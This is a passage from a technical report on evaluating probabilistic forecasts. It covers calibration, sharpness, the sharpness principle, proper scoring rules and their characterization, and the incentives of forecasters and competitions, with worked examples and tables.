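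James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis objected that the 2007 example was artificial because its days are independent of one another. Economic forecasters work with series in which the past matters, and there one can also test whether the PIT values are independent. This answer works if the forecaster's only information is the past of the series itself. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, replied that it fails once forecasters use other information, and gave an example in which standard tests fail even when they don't. Each value in his series depends on the one before it through a rule that multiplies a transformed version of yesterday's value by a large number and keeps only the part after the decimal point, with a little noise added. The series looks like independent draws from N(0, 1), and ordinary PIT tests would accept N(0, 1) as the forecast every day, even though someone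 who knew the rule could forecast each value almost exactly.

### The sharpness diagram

Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend that every comparison of forecasters include an assessment of sharpness, which they measure by the width of prediction intervals. In the simulation the average width is enough, since three of the four forecasters issue intervals of constant width. In real forecasts the width varies from day to day, so Gneiting and colleagues propose a *sharpness diagram*. It has two box plots for each forecaster, one for the widths of the 50 percent intervals and one for the widths of the 90 percent intervals. Each box plot marks the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the widths.

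Their example is hourly wind speed, forecast two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre on the border of Oregon and Washington. They compared 5,136 forecasts from each of three methods. The persistence method builds a distribution from the latest observed speed and its own 19 most recent errors. The autoregressive method fits a standard time-series model to the site's past wind speeds. The regime-switching method also uses readings from towers at two other sites and lets the spread of its forecasts vary with conditions.

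| Method | Average width, 50% interval | Average width, 90% interval | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.63 m/s | 7.51 m/s | 50.9% | 89.2% |
| Autoregressive | 2.74 m/s | 6.55 m/s | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Regime-switching | 2.20 m/s | 5.31 m/s | 51.2% | 88.4% |

The regime-switching method is the sharpest at both levels. Persistence has narrower 50 percent intervals than the autoregressive method but wider 90 percent intervals, so neither of those two is sharper at both levels.

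The average width also doesn't show how much the widths vary, and this variation can be useful. A forecaster who issues intervals 2 m/s wide on steady days and 10 m/s wide on an equal number of gusty days has the same average width as one who issues 6 m/s intervals every day, but only the first tells a wind farm operator which days are risky. In the sharpness diagram for Stateline, the widths of the persistence intervals varied the most and those of the autoregressive intervals the least.

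Interval widths are also hard to compare when calibration differs. The autoregressive 50 percent intervals contained 55.6 percent of the outcomes, so part of their extra width is a calibration error.

### Calibration without knowledge

The climatological forecaster knows the long-run frequencies, but calibration doesn't require that knowledge. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster of yes-or-no events can become calibrated in the long run for any sequence of outcomes, using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster must be able to choose between probabilities at random, and each outcome must not depend on the result of the random draw for its forecast.

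A year later, Foster published a simple procedure that shows how this is possible. The forecaster uses only the probabilities 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent. A probability is on target if it has never been used, or if the frequency of rain on the days it was used is within five points of it. If any probabilities are on target, the forecaster announces one of them.

If none of the forecast probabilities is on target so far, it must have rained too often after the 5 percent forecasts, because the observed frequency can't be far enough below 5 percent to miss. Likewise, it must have rained too seldom after the 95 percent forecasts. So there must be two neighbouring probabilities in between, say 35 and 45 percent, with too much rain after the lower and too little after the higher. The forecaster picks one of them at random, with odds based on the size of their accumulated errors. Rain makes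 the record of the 35 percent forecasts worse and that of the 45 percent forecasts better, and a dry day does the opposite. With these odds, the expected improvement and worsening cancel whether or not it rains, so the errors can't keep growing. A finer grid of probabilities makes the calibration as close as one likes.

The random choice is essential because a forecaster who follows a fixed rule could face weather in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise, and would then never be calibrated.

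A long calibrated record therefore does not prove that a forecaster understands the weather. Where wet and dry days strictly alternate, a forecast of 50 percent every day is calibrated, though anyone who had noticed the pattern could be right every time. Stricter tests of a single forecaster don't fully solve this problem. Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer showed in 2005 that a forecaster who randomizes can pass any given set of statistical tests, including betting games of the kind described earlier. Gneiting and colleagues call this work impressive but note that it does not deal with comparing competing forecasters. Such a comparison would expose the ignorant forecaster, because a constant 50 percent is plainly a poorer forecast than 0 and 100 percent on the right days, though both are calibrated.

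### The conjectured sharpness principle

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that a forecaster who maximized sharpness subject to calibration would be the ideal forecaster, and called this the *sharpness principle*. They deliberately stated it loosely because they did not know which kind of calibration it needed. A weaker version is that any sufficiently calibrated forecaster is at least as spread out as the ideal one. If that were false, maximizing sharpness could lead a forecaster away from the true distribution.

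They showed that a flat PIT histogram is not enough, even for the weaker version. The following numbers illustrate their counterexample. Suppose that unsettled and settled days alternate, and that the temperature's departure from its long-term average has a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 4 °C on unsettled days and 1 °C on settled days. The forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0, 16) and N(0, 4) on unsettled days, and the same shape at half the scale, an equal mixture of N(0, 4) and N(0, 1), on settled days.

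To check the PIT, let q be the p-quantile of the unsettled-day forecast, so that the p-quantile of the settled-day forecast is q/2. On an unsettled day, the true probability of an outcome below q is that of N(0, 16) below q. On a settled day, the true probability of an outcome below q/2 is that of N(0, 1) below q/2, which equals that of N(0, 4) below q. The average of the two is the mixture's probability below q, which is p. This holds for every p, so the PIT values are exactly uniform.

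But this forecaster is sharper than the ideal one. Its forecast variance is 10 on unsettled days, when the true variance is 16, and 2.5 on settled days, when the true variance is 1. The average is 6.25, against 8.5 for the ideal forecaster. The histogram gives equal weight to overconfidence on unsettled days and underconfidence on settled days, but the average variance falls because the reduction of 6 on unsettled days is larger than the increase of 1.5 on settled days.

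Exceedance and marginal calibration, the other two kinds from the 2007 paper, don't suffice either. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) gives an example in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forecaster alternately predicts that it will fall in the lower half and in the upper half. This forecaster is calibrated in both senses, and its forecasts have a quarter of the ideal forecaster's variance.

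Gneiting and colleagues could prove the weaker version only for a forecaster who issues the same distribution F every time. If F is probabilistically calibrated, their Theorem 1 states that

var(F) ≥ (1/T) Σ var(G_t),

where G_t is nature's distribution on occasion t. The two sides are equal only if all the G_t have the same mean. The reason is that a constant forecast with uniform PIT values must be the average of nature's distributions. Its variance is then the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. In the toy model this is 1 + 1 = 2, the variance of the climatological forecast.

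Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, claimed to extend this result to every forecaster with uniform PIT values, whether or not the forecasts vary. The temperature example contradicts this. The proof treats the PIT value as independent of the occasion it comes from, but in that example a PIT near 0 or 1 is more likely to come from an unsettled day. Pal (2010) published a one-page correction, *Amendments and Corrections*, in *Biometrika*. Machete sets out Pal's own counterexample, which uses exponential distributions.

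### Auto-calibration settles the question

The forecasts in each of these counterexamples are calibrated only in a weak sense. On the unsettled days above, the forecaster states a variance of 10 and the outcomes have a variance of 16, so the forecasts are not auto-calibrated. Tsyplakov showed that the sharpness principle is true if the forecasts must be auto-calibrated.

The proof takes a few lines. Let S(F, y) be the penalty that a scoring rule gives to the forecast F when the outcome is y. Let e(F) be the average penalty F would receive if outcomes really were drawn from F, which is the *entropy* of F under that scoring rule. Now consider all the occasions on which an auto-calibrated forecaster issued one particular F. By definition, the outcomes on those occasions have distribution F, so their average penalty is

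E[S(F, Y) | F] = e(F).

Averaging over all the forecasts the forecaster issues gives

E[S(F, Y)] = E[e(F)].

The left side is the mean score, which depends on the outcomes. The right side depends only on the forecasts and is lower when they are more concentrated, so it measures sharpness. Ranking auto-calibrated forecasters by mean score is therefore the same as ranking them by sharpness.

It remains to show that the ideal forecaster comes first. Let Ω be the available information, G the true distribution of the outcome given Ω, and H any other forecast based on Ω. Under a proper scoring rule, the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty, so

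E[S(G, Y) | Ω] ≤ E[S(H, Y) | Ω],

and the inequality survives averaging over all occasions. The ideal forecaster has the lowest mean score. Because it is auto-calibrated, it is also the sharpest auto-calibrated forecaster.

Holzmann and Eulert prove that the ideal forecast is the only one to reach this minimum if the scoring rule is strictly proper. They also compare two forecasters who each make perfect use of what they know, one of whom knows everything the other does and more. The better-informed forecaster has the lower mean score unless the extra information is irrelevant to the outcome once the rest is known. By the argument above, this forecaster is also sharper.

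*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) adds to the toy model a more realistic forecaster, who sees a noisy reading of μ and treats it as exact. The table gives the results for the logarithmic score when the noise has variance 0.5. The "recalibrated" forecaster has the same reading but allows for the noise by moving the centre of the forecast toward 0 and widening its spread.

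| Forecaster | Auto-calibrated | Variance of the forecast | Mean entropy | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | yes | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Recalibrated | yes | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Climatological | yes | 2 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Noisily informed | no | 1 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| Sign-biased, N(−μ, 1) | no | 1 | 1.42 | 3.42 |

The last two columns match for the three auto-calibrated forecasters. The other two issue forecasts as concentrated as the ideal forecaster's, but they score worse because their confidence is not justified.

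The noisily informed forecaster is also the principle's main practical difficulty. Tsyplakov concedes that perfect auto-calibration may be out of reach, and Pohle argues that forecasters often have to choose between using more information at the risk of miscalibration and ignoring it to stay safe. In the toy model, taking the noisy reading at face value scores better than the climatological forecast when the noise variance is 0.5, but worse when it is above about 0.69. Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration can't decide between these options, because it rules out the noisily informed forecaster from the start. A proper score can, since it penalizes both miscalibration and ignored information on a single scale. Pohle therefore proposes judging forecasts by how much useful information they contain and how far they are from auto-calibration, which can both be defined for any forecast.

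### Which forecast is sharper?

The derivation uses the entropy of the chosen scoring rule, which differs between rules. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the entropy is σ/√π under the CRPS and ½ log(2πeσ²) under the logarithmic score. Both increase with σ, so they always rank normal forecasts by sharpness in the same order. In the toy model, the CRPS entropy is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one, close to the simulated scores of 0.56 and 0.78.

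For other shapes they can disagree. Suppose a front will pass either before or after noon, and a forecaster gives equal chances to a high near 14 °C and one near 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C around each. Another forecaster issues a normal forecast centred on 17 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Measure (lower is sharper) | Two-peaked forecast | Normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
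| Standard deviation | 3.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Width of the central 90% interval | 7.3 °C | 6.6 °C |
| CRPS entropy | 1.64 °C | 1.13 °C |
| Logarithmic entropy | 1.42 | 2.11 |

The two-peaked forecast is sharper by logarithmic entropy because it rules out most temperatures, but less sharp by the other measures because its peaks are far apart. Machete prefers entropy to variance for this reason, and warns that with asymmetric distributions even the ranking by interval width can depend on the probability level chosen for the interval.

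More recently, Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposed a measure of sharpness based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It measures how unequally the forecast divides probability among the possible outcomes. For n outcomes, sort the probabilities from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₙ₎, and compute

Σ p₍ⱼ₎ (2j − n − 1)/(n − 1).

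The result is 0 if the forecast gives all outcomes equal probability and 1 if the forecast is certain. It rises whenever probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one without changing their order. With four outcomes, a forecast that splits its probability evenly between two of them gets 0.67, and one that splits it 75 to 25 gets 0.83. A simpler measure, the distance from the uniform distribution, gives both forecasts 0.67.

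Syrjänen objects to variance because it depends on where the probability lies as well as on how concentrated it is. He objects to entropy because it is harder to interpret and, for continuous quantities, changes with the unit. Converting a temperature forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, raises its logarithmic entropy by 0.59. The Gini-type measure avoids both problems, but it ignores the distance between outcomes. A seasonal forecast split evenly between cold and warm gets the same value, 0.5, as one split evenly between cold and near normal, though the second leaves a farmer with a much narrower range of weather to plan for. For continuous quantities, the measure's basic definition also requires a bounded range of possible outcomes.

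Syrjänen presents the measure as a diagnostic to use alongside calibration checks and proper scores. One can compute it for a single forecast before the outcome is known, whereas a score requires the outcome. Like every measure of sharpness, it would give the sign-biased forecaster the same value as the ideal one, because both issue distributions of the same shape.

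## Why must a scoring rule be proper?

The proof that the ideal forecaster comes first assumed a scoring rule under which the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty. Many plausible rules lack this property. One such rule penalizes a rain forecast by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent. If the forecast is 70 percent, the penalty is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the forecast is 100 percent, the penalty is 0 on a wet day and 1 on a dry one, so the expected penalty is only 0.30.

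If q is the probability the forecaster believes and p the one they state, the expected absolute error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

For a given belief this is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not gets the lowest value by forecasting 100 percent, and anyone who thinks it is less likely than not gets it by forecasting 0.

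Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes the problem. The expected penalty becomes

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if p = q. With a belief of 70 percent, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

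### The definition

Let S(F, G) be the expected value of the penalty S(F, y) when the outcome y has distribution G. A scoring rule is *proper* if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

so that a forecaster who believes G can't expect to do better than by stating G. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when F = G. The stricter version matters because a rule that charges everyone the same penalty is proper, though useless. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, leaves it proper, since neither change affects which forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

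Propriety matters even for computer models, which have no motive to shade their forecasts, because G can also be the true distribution, as in the earlier proof. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) argues that only proper scores evaluate forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone wants to influence a forecaster. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70 percent on half of the days and 30 percent on the others. One system states these probabilities, and another rounds them to 100 and 0. The rounding system has the lower expected absolute error, 0.30 against 0.42, so a weather service that relied on that comparison would buy the wrong system. The Brier score correctly favors the first system, 0.21 to 0.30.

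### Every proper score is a tangent

There is a complete description of the proper scores, which is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event. The expected penalty for stating p when the chance of rain is q is

S(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

For a fixed p, this is a straight line in q. Its height is the penalty after a dry day at q = 0 and the penalty after rain at q = 1. Choosing a scoring rule therefore amounts to choosing one line for each probability a forecaster might state.

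Let H(q) = S(q, q) be the expected penalty of an honest forecaster. The rule is proper if no line passes below the curve H anywhere, so that each line touches the curve at its own p and otherwise lies on or above it. A curve that forms the lower edge of a family of straight lines is *concave*, meaning that it bulges upwards, and the lines are its tangents. Reading off the heights of the tangent at p gives the two penalties:

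S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p),
S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p).

If H(p) = p(1 − p), the slope is H′(p) = 1 − 2p. Then S(p, 1) = p − p² + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = p − p² − p(1 − 2p) = p², which is the Brier score. At p = 0.7, the curve has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent reaches 0.09 at q = 1 and 0.49 at q = 0. These are the Brier penalties for a 70 percent forecast of rain on a wet day and a dry day.

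Gneiting and Raftery proved the general theorem, which holds for any kind of outcome. It covers "regular" scoring rules, which roughly means those whose expected penalty for an honest forecaster is always finite. In the penalty form that Waghmare and Ziegel give, a regular rule is proper if and only if there is a concave function H, defined on the possible forecasts, such that

S(F, y) = H(F) + h_F(y) − ∫ h_F dF.

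Here h_F is a *supergradient* of H at F, the counterpart of the slope. It is a function of the outcome that satisfies

H(G) ≤ H(F) + ∫ h_F dG − ∫ h_F dF for every G,

which says that the tangent at F never passes below H. The rule is strictly proper if and only if H is strictly concave, with no straight stretches.

Suppose first that S has the stated form. Averaging it over outcomes drawn from G gives the right-hand side of the supergradient inequality, so S(F, G) ≥ H(G). Setting F = G gives S(G, G) = H(G). Therefore S(F, G) ≥ S(G, G), which is the definition of a proper score.

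Now suppose that S is proper, and define H(G) = S(G, G). Propriety means that H(G) is the minimum of S(F, G) over all forecasts F. Each S(F, G) averages the score over outcomes drawn from G, so it is linear in G, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The function h_F(y) = S(F, y) is a supergradient of H at F, because the inequality then reduces to H(G) ≤ S(F, G), which holds because S is proper. Substituting this h_F into the formula gives S(F, y).

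The result took half a century to reach this form. According to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, McCarthy stated a version in 1956 without proof. Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971) generalized it using convex analysis, and Savage treated finitely many outcomes the same year. The theorem also shows how to construct scores, since any smooth, strictly concave curve yields a strictly proper one. For yes-or-no events such as rain, it guarantees that raising the forecast probability never worsens the score when the event occurs, because the slope of a concave curve never increases.

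A curve with straight stretches gives a score that is proper but not strictly proper. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a standard argument to turn an improper rule into a proper one by giving each forecaster the penalty their best report would have received under the old rule. Applied to the absolute error, this scores anyone who thinks rain more likely than not as if they had said 100 percent. The penalty is 0 if the more likely outcome occurs and 1 if it doesn't, which is the *zero-one score*. Its H(q) is the smaller of q and 1 − q, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a peak at one half. The new rule no longer rewards lying, but it gives forecasts of 60 and 99 percent the same penalty, so forecasters have no incentive to distinguish between them.

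### Entropy and divergence

The function H is the *entropy* that measured sharpness in the earlier proof. What a wrong forecast costs on top of it is the *divergence*,

d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G),

which is never negative under a proper score. Under a strictly proper score it is zero only if F = G. In the picture of lines and curves, it is the gap at G between the tangent drawn at F and the curve. For the Brier score the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)², the two terms of the expected penalty calculated above.

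For the logarithmic score, with a finite number of outcomes, the expected penalty of stating probabilities pᵢ when the true ones are qᵢ is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy and divergence are therefore

H(q) = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ,
d(p, q) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

These are the *Shannon entropy* and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from information theory. Finding a forecast with a low mean logarithmic score therefore means finding one with a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

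A divergence need not be symmetric. Under the logarithmic score, forecasting 90 percent when the true chance is 70 percent raises the expected penalty by 0.154, whereas forecasting 70 percent when the true chance is 90 percent raises it by 0.116. Under the Brier score, the increase is 0.04 in both cases. Savage showed that, for yes-or-no events, the divergence of a proper score is symmetric only if it is proportional to (p − q)².

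Not every measure of distance yields a proper score. Since S(F, G) is linear in G, there must be an entropy H(G) that, when added to the distance, makes the sum linear in G for every F. The distance |p − q| fails because it has a corner at q = p. To cancel the corner for every p, H would need a corner at every point, which no concave function has. Waghmare and Ziegel note that of the φ-divergences, a large family that includes the Hellinger and total variation distances, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence belongs to a proper score.

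### A test on sea-level pressure

Gneiting and Raftery's case study shows how an improper score can affect real forecasts. The University of Washington ran a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest, starting a weather model from the analyses of five different weather centres. The data were 16,015 records from January to June 2000, each containing the five 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure and the observed pressure.

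The ensemble was overconfident. The root-mean-square error of its mean was 3.30 millibars (mb), which is 1.55 times the typical spread of its members (the square root of their average variance), 2.13 mb. A simple repair is to issue a normal distribution centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's, where r is called the inflation factor. Gneiting and Raftery calculated the mean score for values of r up to 5 under six scoring rules and noted which value scored best under each rule. One would expect the best r to be above 1, possibly near 1.55.

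| Scoring rule | Proper | Best inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | yes | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | yes | 2.41 |
| Linear score | no | 0.05 |
| Probability score | no | 0.02 |

All four proper scores improved with wider forecasts. In a separate check, the 50 percent intervals contained half of the outcomes at r = 1.78, and the 90 percent intervals contained 90 percent of them at r = 2.11. The two improper scores improved with forecasts even narrower than the originals. A factor of 0.05 would give an ensemble of typical spread a standard deviation of about 0.1 mb, although the forecasts were usually wrong by several millibars.

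The *linear score* is minus the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, without the logarithm. If the forecaster believes the density g and states f, the expected penalty is

−∫ f(x) g(x) dx.

The integral is an average of the heights of g, weighted by f, so it is largest when all the weight sits where g is highest. The best strategy is to claim certainty about the most likely value, for the same reason that the absolute error rewards a forecast of 100 percent. If the outcome follows N(0, 1), forecasting that distribution scores −0.28 on average. Forecasting that the outcome is certain to fall within half a unit of zero gets a better score, −0.38, although the outcome falls there only 38 percent of the time.

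The *probability score* is minus the probability that the forecast gave to a range around the outcome, here 1 mb on either side. It is also linear in the forecast, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by putting all the probability at the centre of the 2 mb range most likely to contain the outcome. Meteorologists had used it to assess ensembles. Laurence Wilson, one of the meteorologists who proposed it, later contrasted linear scores with commonly used proper scores in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts* (2008).

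Statisticians have made a similar mistake in comparing models. The *predictive model choice criterion* penalizes both error and vagueness by adding the squared error of the predictive mean to the predictive variance. If the outcome has variance v, a forecaster who states the right mean has an expected squared error of v, and the criterion adds the stated variance to that. The expected penalty is therefore 2v if the forecaster states the true variance, but only v if they state a variance of zero.

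The proper scores also give different best values of the factor r. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score, and a normal distribution with a rescaled ensemble spread is not the true distribution for any r, so the best r depends on the score. The logarithmic score gave the largest factor because it severely penalizes a very low density at the outcome, and the ensemble members sometimes agreed almost perfectly and were wrong.

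### When the forecaster cares about something else

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they want to minimize their expected penalty, and in several common situations they have a different goal.

One is risk aversion. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 receives 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is a fixed sum minus a Brier penalty. An honest report pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain 75 and reports 0.5. Less cautious analysts distort their reports less. Under the exponential utility that Liu and Saona assume, the best report is 0.70 for someone who values a coin toss for 100 or nothing at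 42, and 0.60 for someone who values it at 19.

If the payer knows the analyst's attitude to risk exactly, they can restore honesty by changing the payments. Liu and Saona prove a counterpart of the characterization theorem for this case: with s as the payment and θ as the degree of risk aversion, the transformed payments e^(−θs) must be tangents to a positive concave function. Because the payer seldom knows θ in practice, Liu and Saona also find which rules are proper for every θ. Unless the report claims certainty, such a rule either ignores the report or pays a fixed higher amount when the outcome reported as more likely occurs. The second kind is a version of the zero-one score and can reveal only which outcome the analyst thinks more likely. Paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize avoids the problem, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize.

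Distortion also arises when some outcomes count for more than others. If a payer multiplies the Brier penalty by w whenever the event occurs, a forecaster who believes q does best to state

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If critics pay ten times as much attention to forecasts of a financial crisis when one occurs, a forecaster who puts the chance at 5 percent does best to say 34 percent. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that impatience also gives forecasters a reason to misstate probabilities when the date of an event is unknown and they receive their scores as soon as it occurs. For example, Alice leads a best-of-three series by one game to nil, and a forecaster states the chance that she will win it. She can win the series in game two or game three, but she can lose it only in game three. If the games are even, her chance of winning the series is 75 percent.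 A forecaster who gives a score after game two 1.5 times the weight of one after game three does best to say 80 percent.

Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in data from the forecasting platform Metaculus that forecasters respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that they will happen early. The direction of the incentive depends on the question, though. A forecaster asked whether Alice's opponent will win has a reason to report too low a probability.

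A forecast can also change the outcome it is about. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), an agent takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The forecaster gives the better action a 20 percent chance, which is too low, and the worse one its true chance, 25 percent. The agent takes the worse action, so the false forecast is never tested. The Brier score rewards this because an event with a 25 percent chance has low entropy, so a correct forecast of it has an expected penalty of 0.19. If the better action's true chance were 40 percent, say, honest forecasts would lead the agent to take it, and the expected penalty would be 0.24. Scoring the forecaster by the agent's success removes the incentive, but that rule is only proper, not strictly proper, because every forecast that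 leads to the right action scores the same.

### One prize for the best score

Few organizations pay forecasters according to their scores. They instead run contests, add up a proper score for each entrant and reward those with the best totals, so entrants care about their rank. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the simplest case in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Two forecasters compete on a single event. One believes its probability is 0.8, and the other believes it is 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20 percent chance. If the first instead states anything above 0.9 while the other stays honest, the first wins whenever the event happens, which that forecaster thinks has an 80 percent chance. The exaggeration raises the first forecaster's expected Brier penalty but also raises the expected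 chance of winning.

People do play this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to forecast college basketball games, said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

No choice of scoring rule can fix this completely. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule is strictly truthful. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities. Many different reports must therefore lead to the same result, so an honest report can't always be strictly better than the alternatives.

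They therefore use a lottery. With n forecasters and a strictly proper penalty between 0 and 1, each wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (average penalty of the others − own penalty).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster can't influence the others' average penalty, so subtracting it is harmless, and the best way to win is to minimize one's own penalty. Dividing each score by the total would also give probabilities, but the total differs between outcomes, so this would weight the outcomes unequally and bring back the distortion described above. With the Brier score as the penalty, the forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival who says 0.9 has the following chances of winning.

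| Report | Lowest penalty wins | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 49.4% |

The table also shows that the lottery is weak because its result is close to a coin toss. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is small when n is large. Witkowski and colleagues' second mechanism holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most of them. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains strictly optimal as long as the entrants believe that information about one event tells them nothing about the others. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends the design to an organizer who must choose a forecaster to follow in every round. Honesty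 stays optimal whichever later round an entrant hopes to be chosen in, and the organizer's average loss approaches that of the best forecaster.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a large number of events does not generally make honesty the best strategy, although many organizers assume it does because luck then matters less. Even the best forecaster may have reason to misreport. Suppose that one entrant knows that each event has a 90 percent chance, while all the others say 50 percent and so receive a penalty of 0.25 per event. The expert who says 90 percent beats them if more than 70 percent of the events happen, but by saying 70 percent needs only more than 60 percent of them. With 11 events, this hedge cuts the risk of losing from 1.9 to 0.3 percent. The expert accepts a worse expected score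 for a better chance of winning, while a weak entrant improves its chance by taking risks.

The benefit is tiny in a long contest that the expert would almost surely win anyway, but Monroe and colleagues prove that, with enough events, the entrants can't all be nearly honest in equilibrium in this setting. They also find that two forecasters will be approximately honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the opponent's reports and the outcomes.

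In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used a truthful lottery, which they attribute partly to the randomness. Their own proposal has no lottery and aims to reduce the effect of noise in the outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 5 percent happens, a good forecaster who said 6 percent scores badly. They therefore score each entrant against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, weighted by how well they fit the outcomes. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted performance on new questions better than the usual scores did. It is less clear whether entrants would be honest, since the mechanism is too complex to analyse directly. Scoring against peers could also penalize a forecaster who knows something that nobody else does.

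## Which proper scores are in use, and what does each reward?

Every concave function yields a proper score, so there are infinitely many, but only a few are in regular use. The choice depends on the form of the forecast and partly on custom. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and the CRPS is the most popular score among meteorologists for forecasts of numerical quantities.

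### Events and categories

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. It has no unit and ranges from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score is −log p if the event occurs and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms, which this report uses, and the bit with base-2 logarithms. The cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers in machine learning is based on the logarithmic score.

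The spherical score, which comes from psychology, is less common. In penalty form, if outcome i occurs, it is

S(p, i) = −pᵢ / √(Σ pⱼ²).

The spherical score represents the forecast p as an arrow whose coordinates are the stated probabilities. The score is minus the cosine of the angle between this arrow and the axis of the outcome that occurred, so lower is better. If the true probabilities are q, the expected score is minus the length of q times the cosine of the angle between p and q. It is lowest when the two arrows point the same way, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that happens only if p = q. The score has no unit, and a value such as −0.92 is hard to explain to anyone who has to use it.

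| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.71 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | −0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for probabilities near zero. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance and a forecaster says 0.1 percent. This error raises the expected Brier score by less than 1 percent, from 0.0099 to 0.00998, but it raises the expected logarithmic score by 25 percent, from 0.056 to 0.070. An insurer who used the Brier score to compare flood forecasters would therefore see almost no effect from a tenfold error in a rare risk.

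Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who once gives probability 0 to an event that then occurs has an infinite mean score, however good the other forecasts were. Dropping the worst scores before averaging is a poor remedy. If an evaluator ignores the worst 1 percent, a forecaster of events that happen half a percent of the time can give probability 0 every time and will usually receive no penalty.

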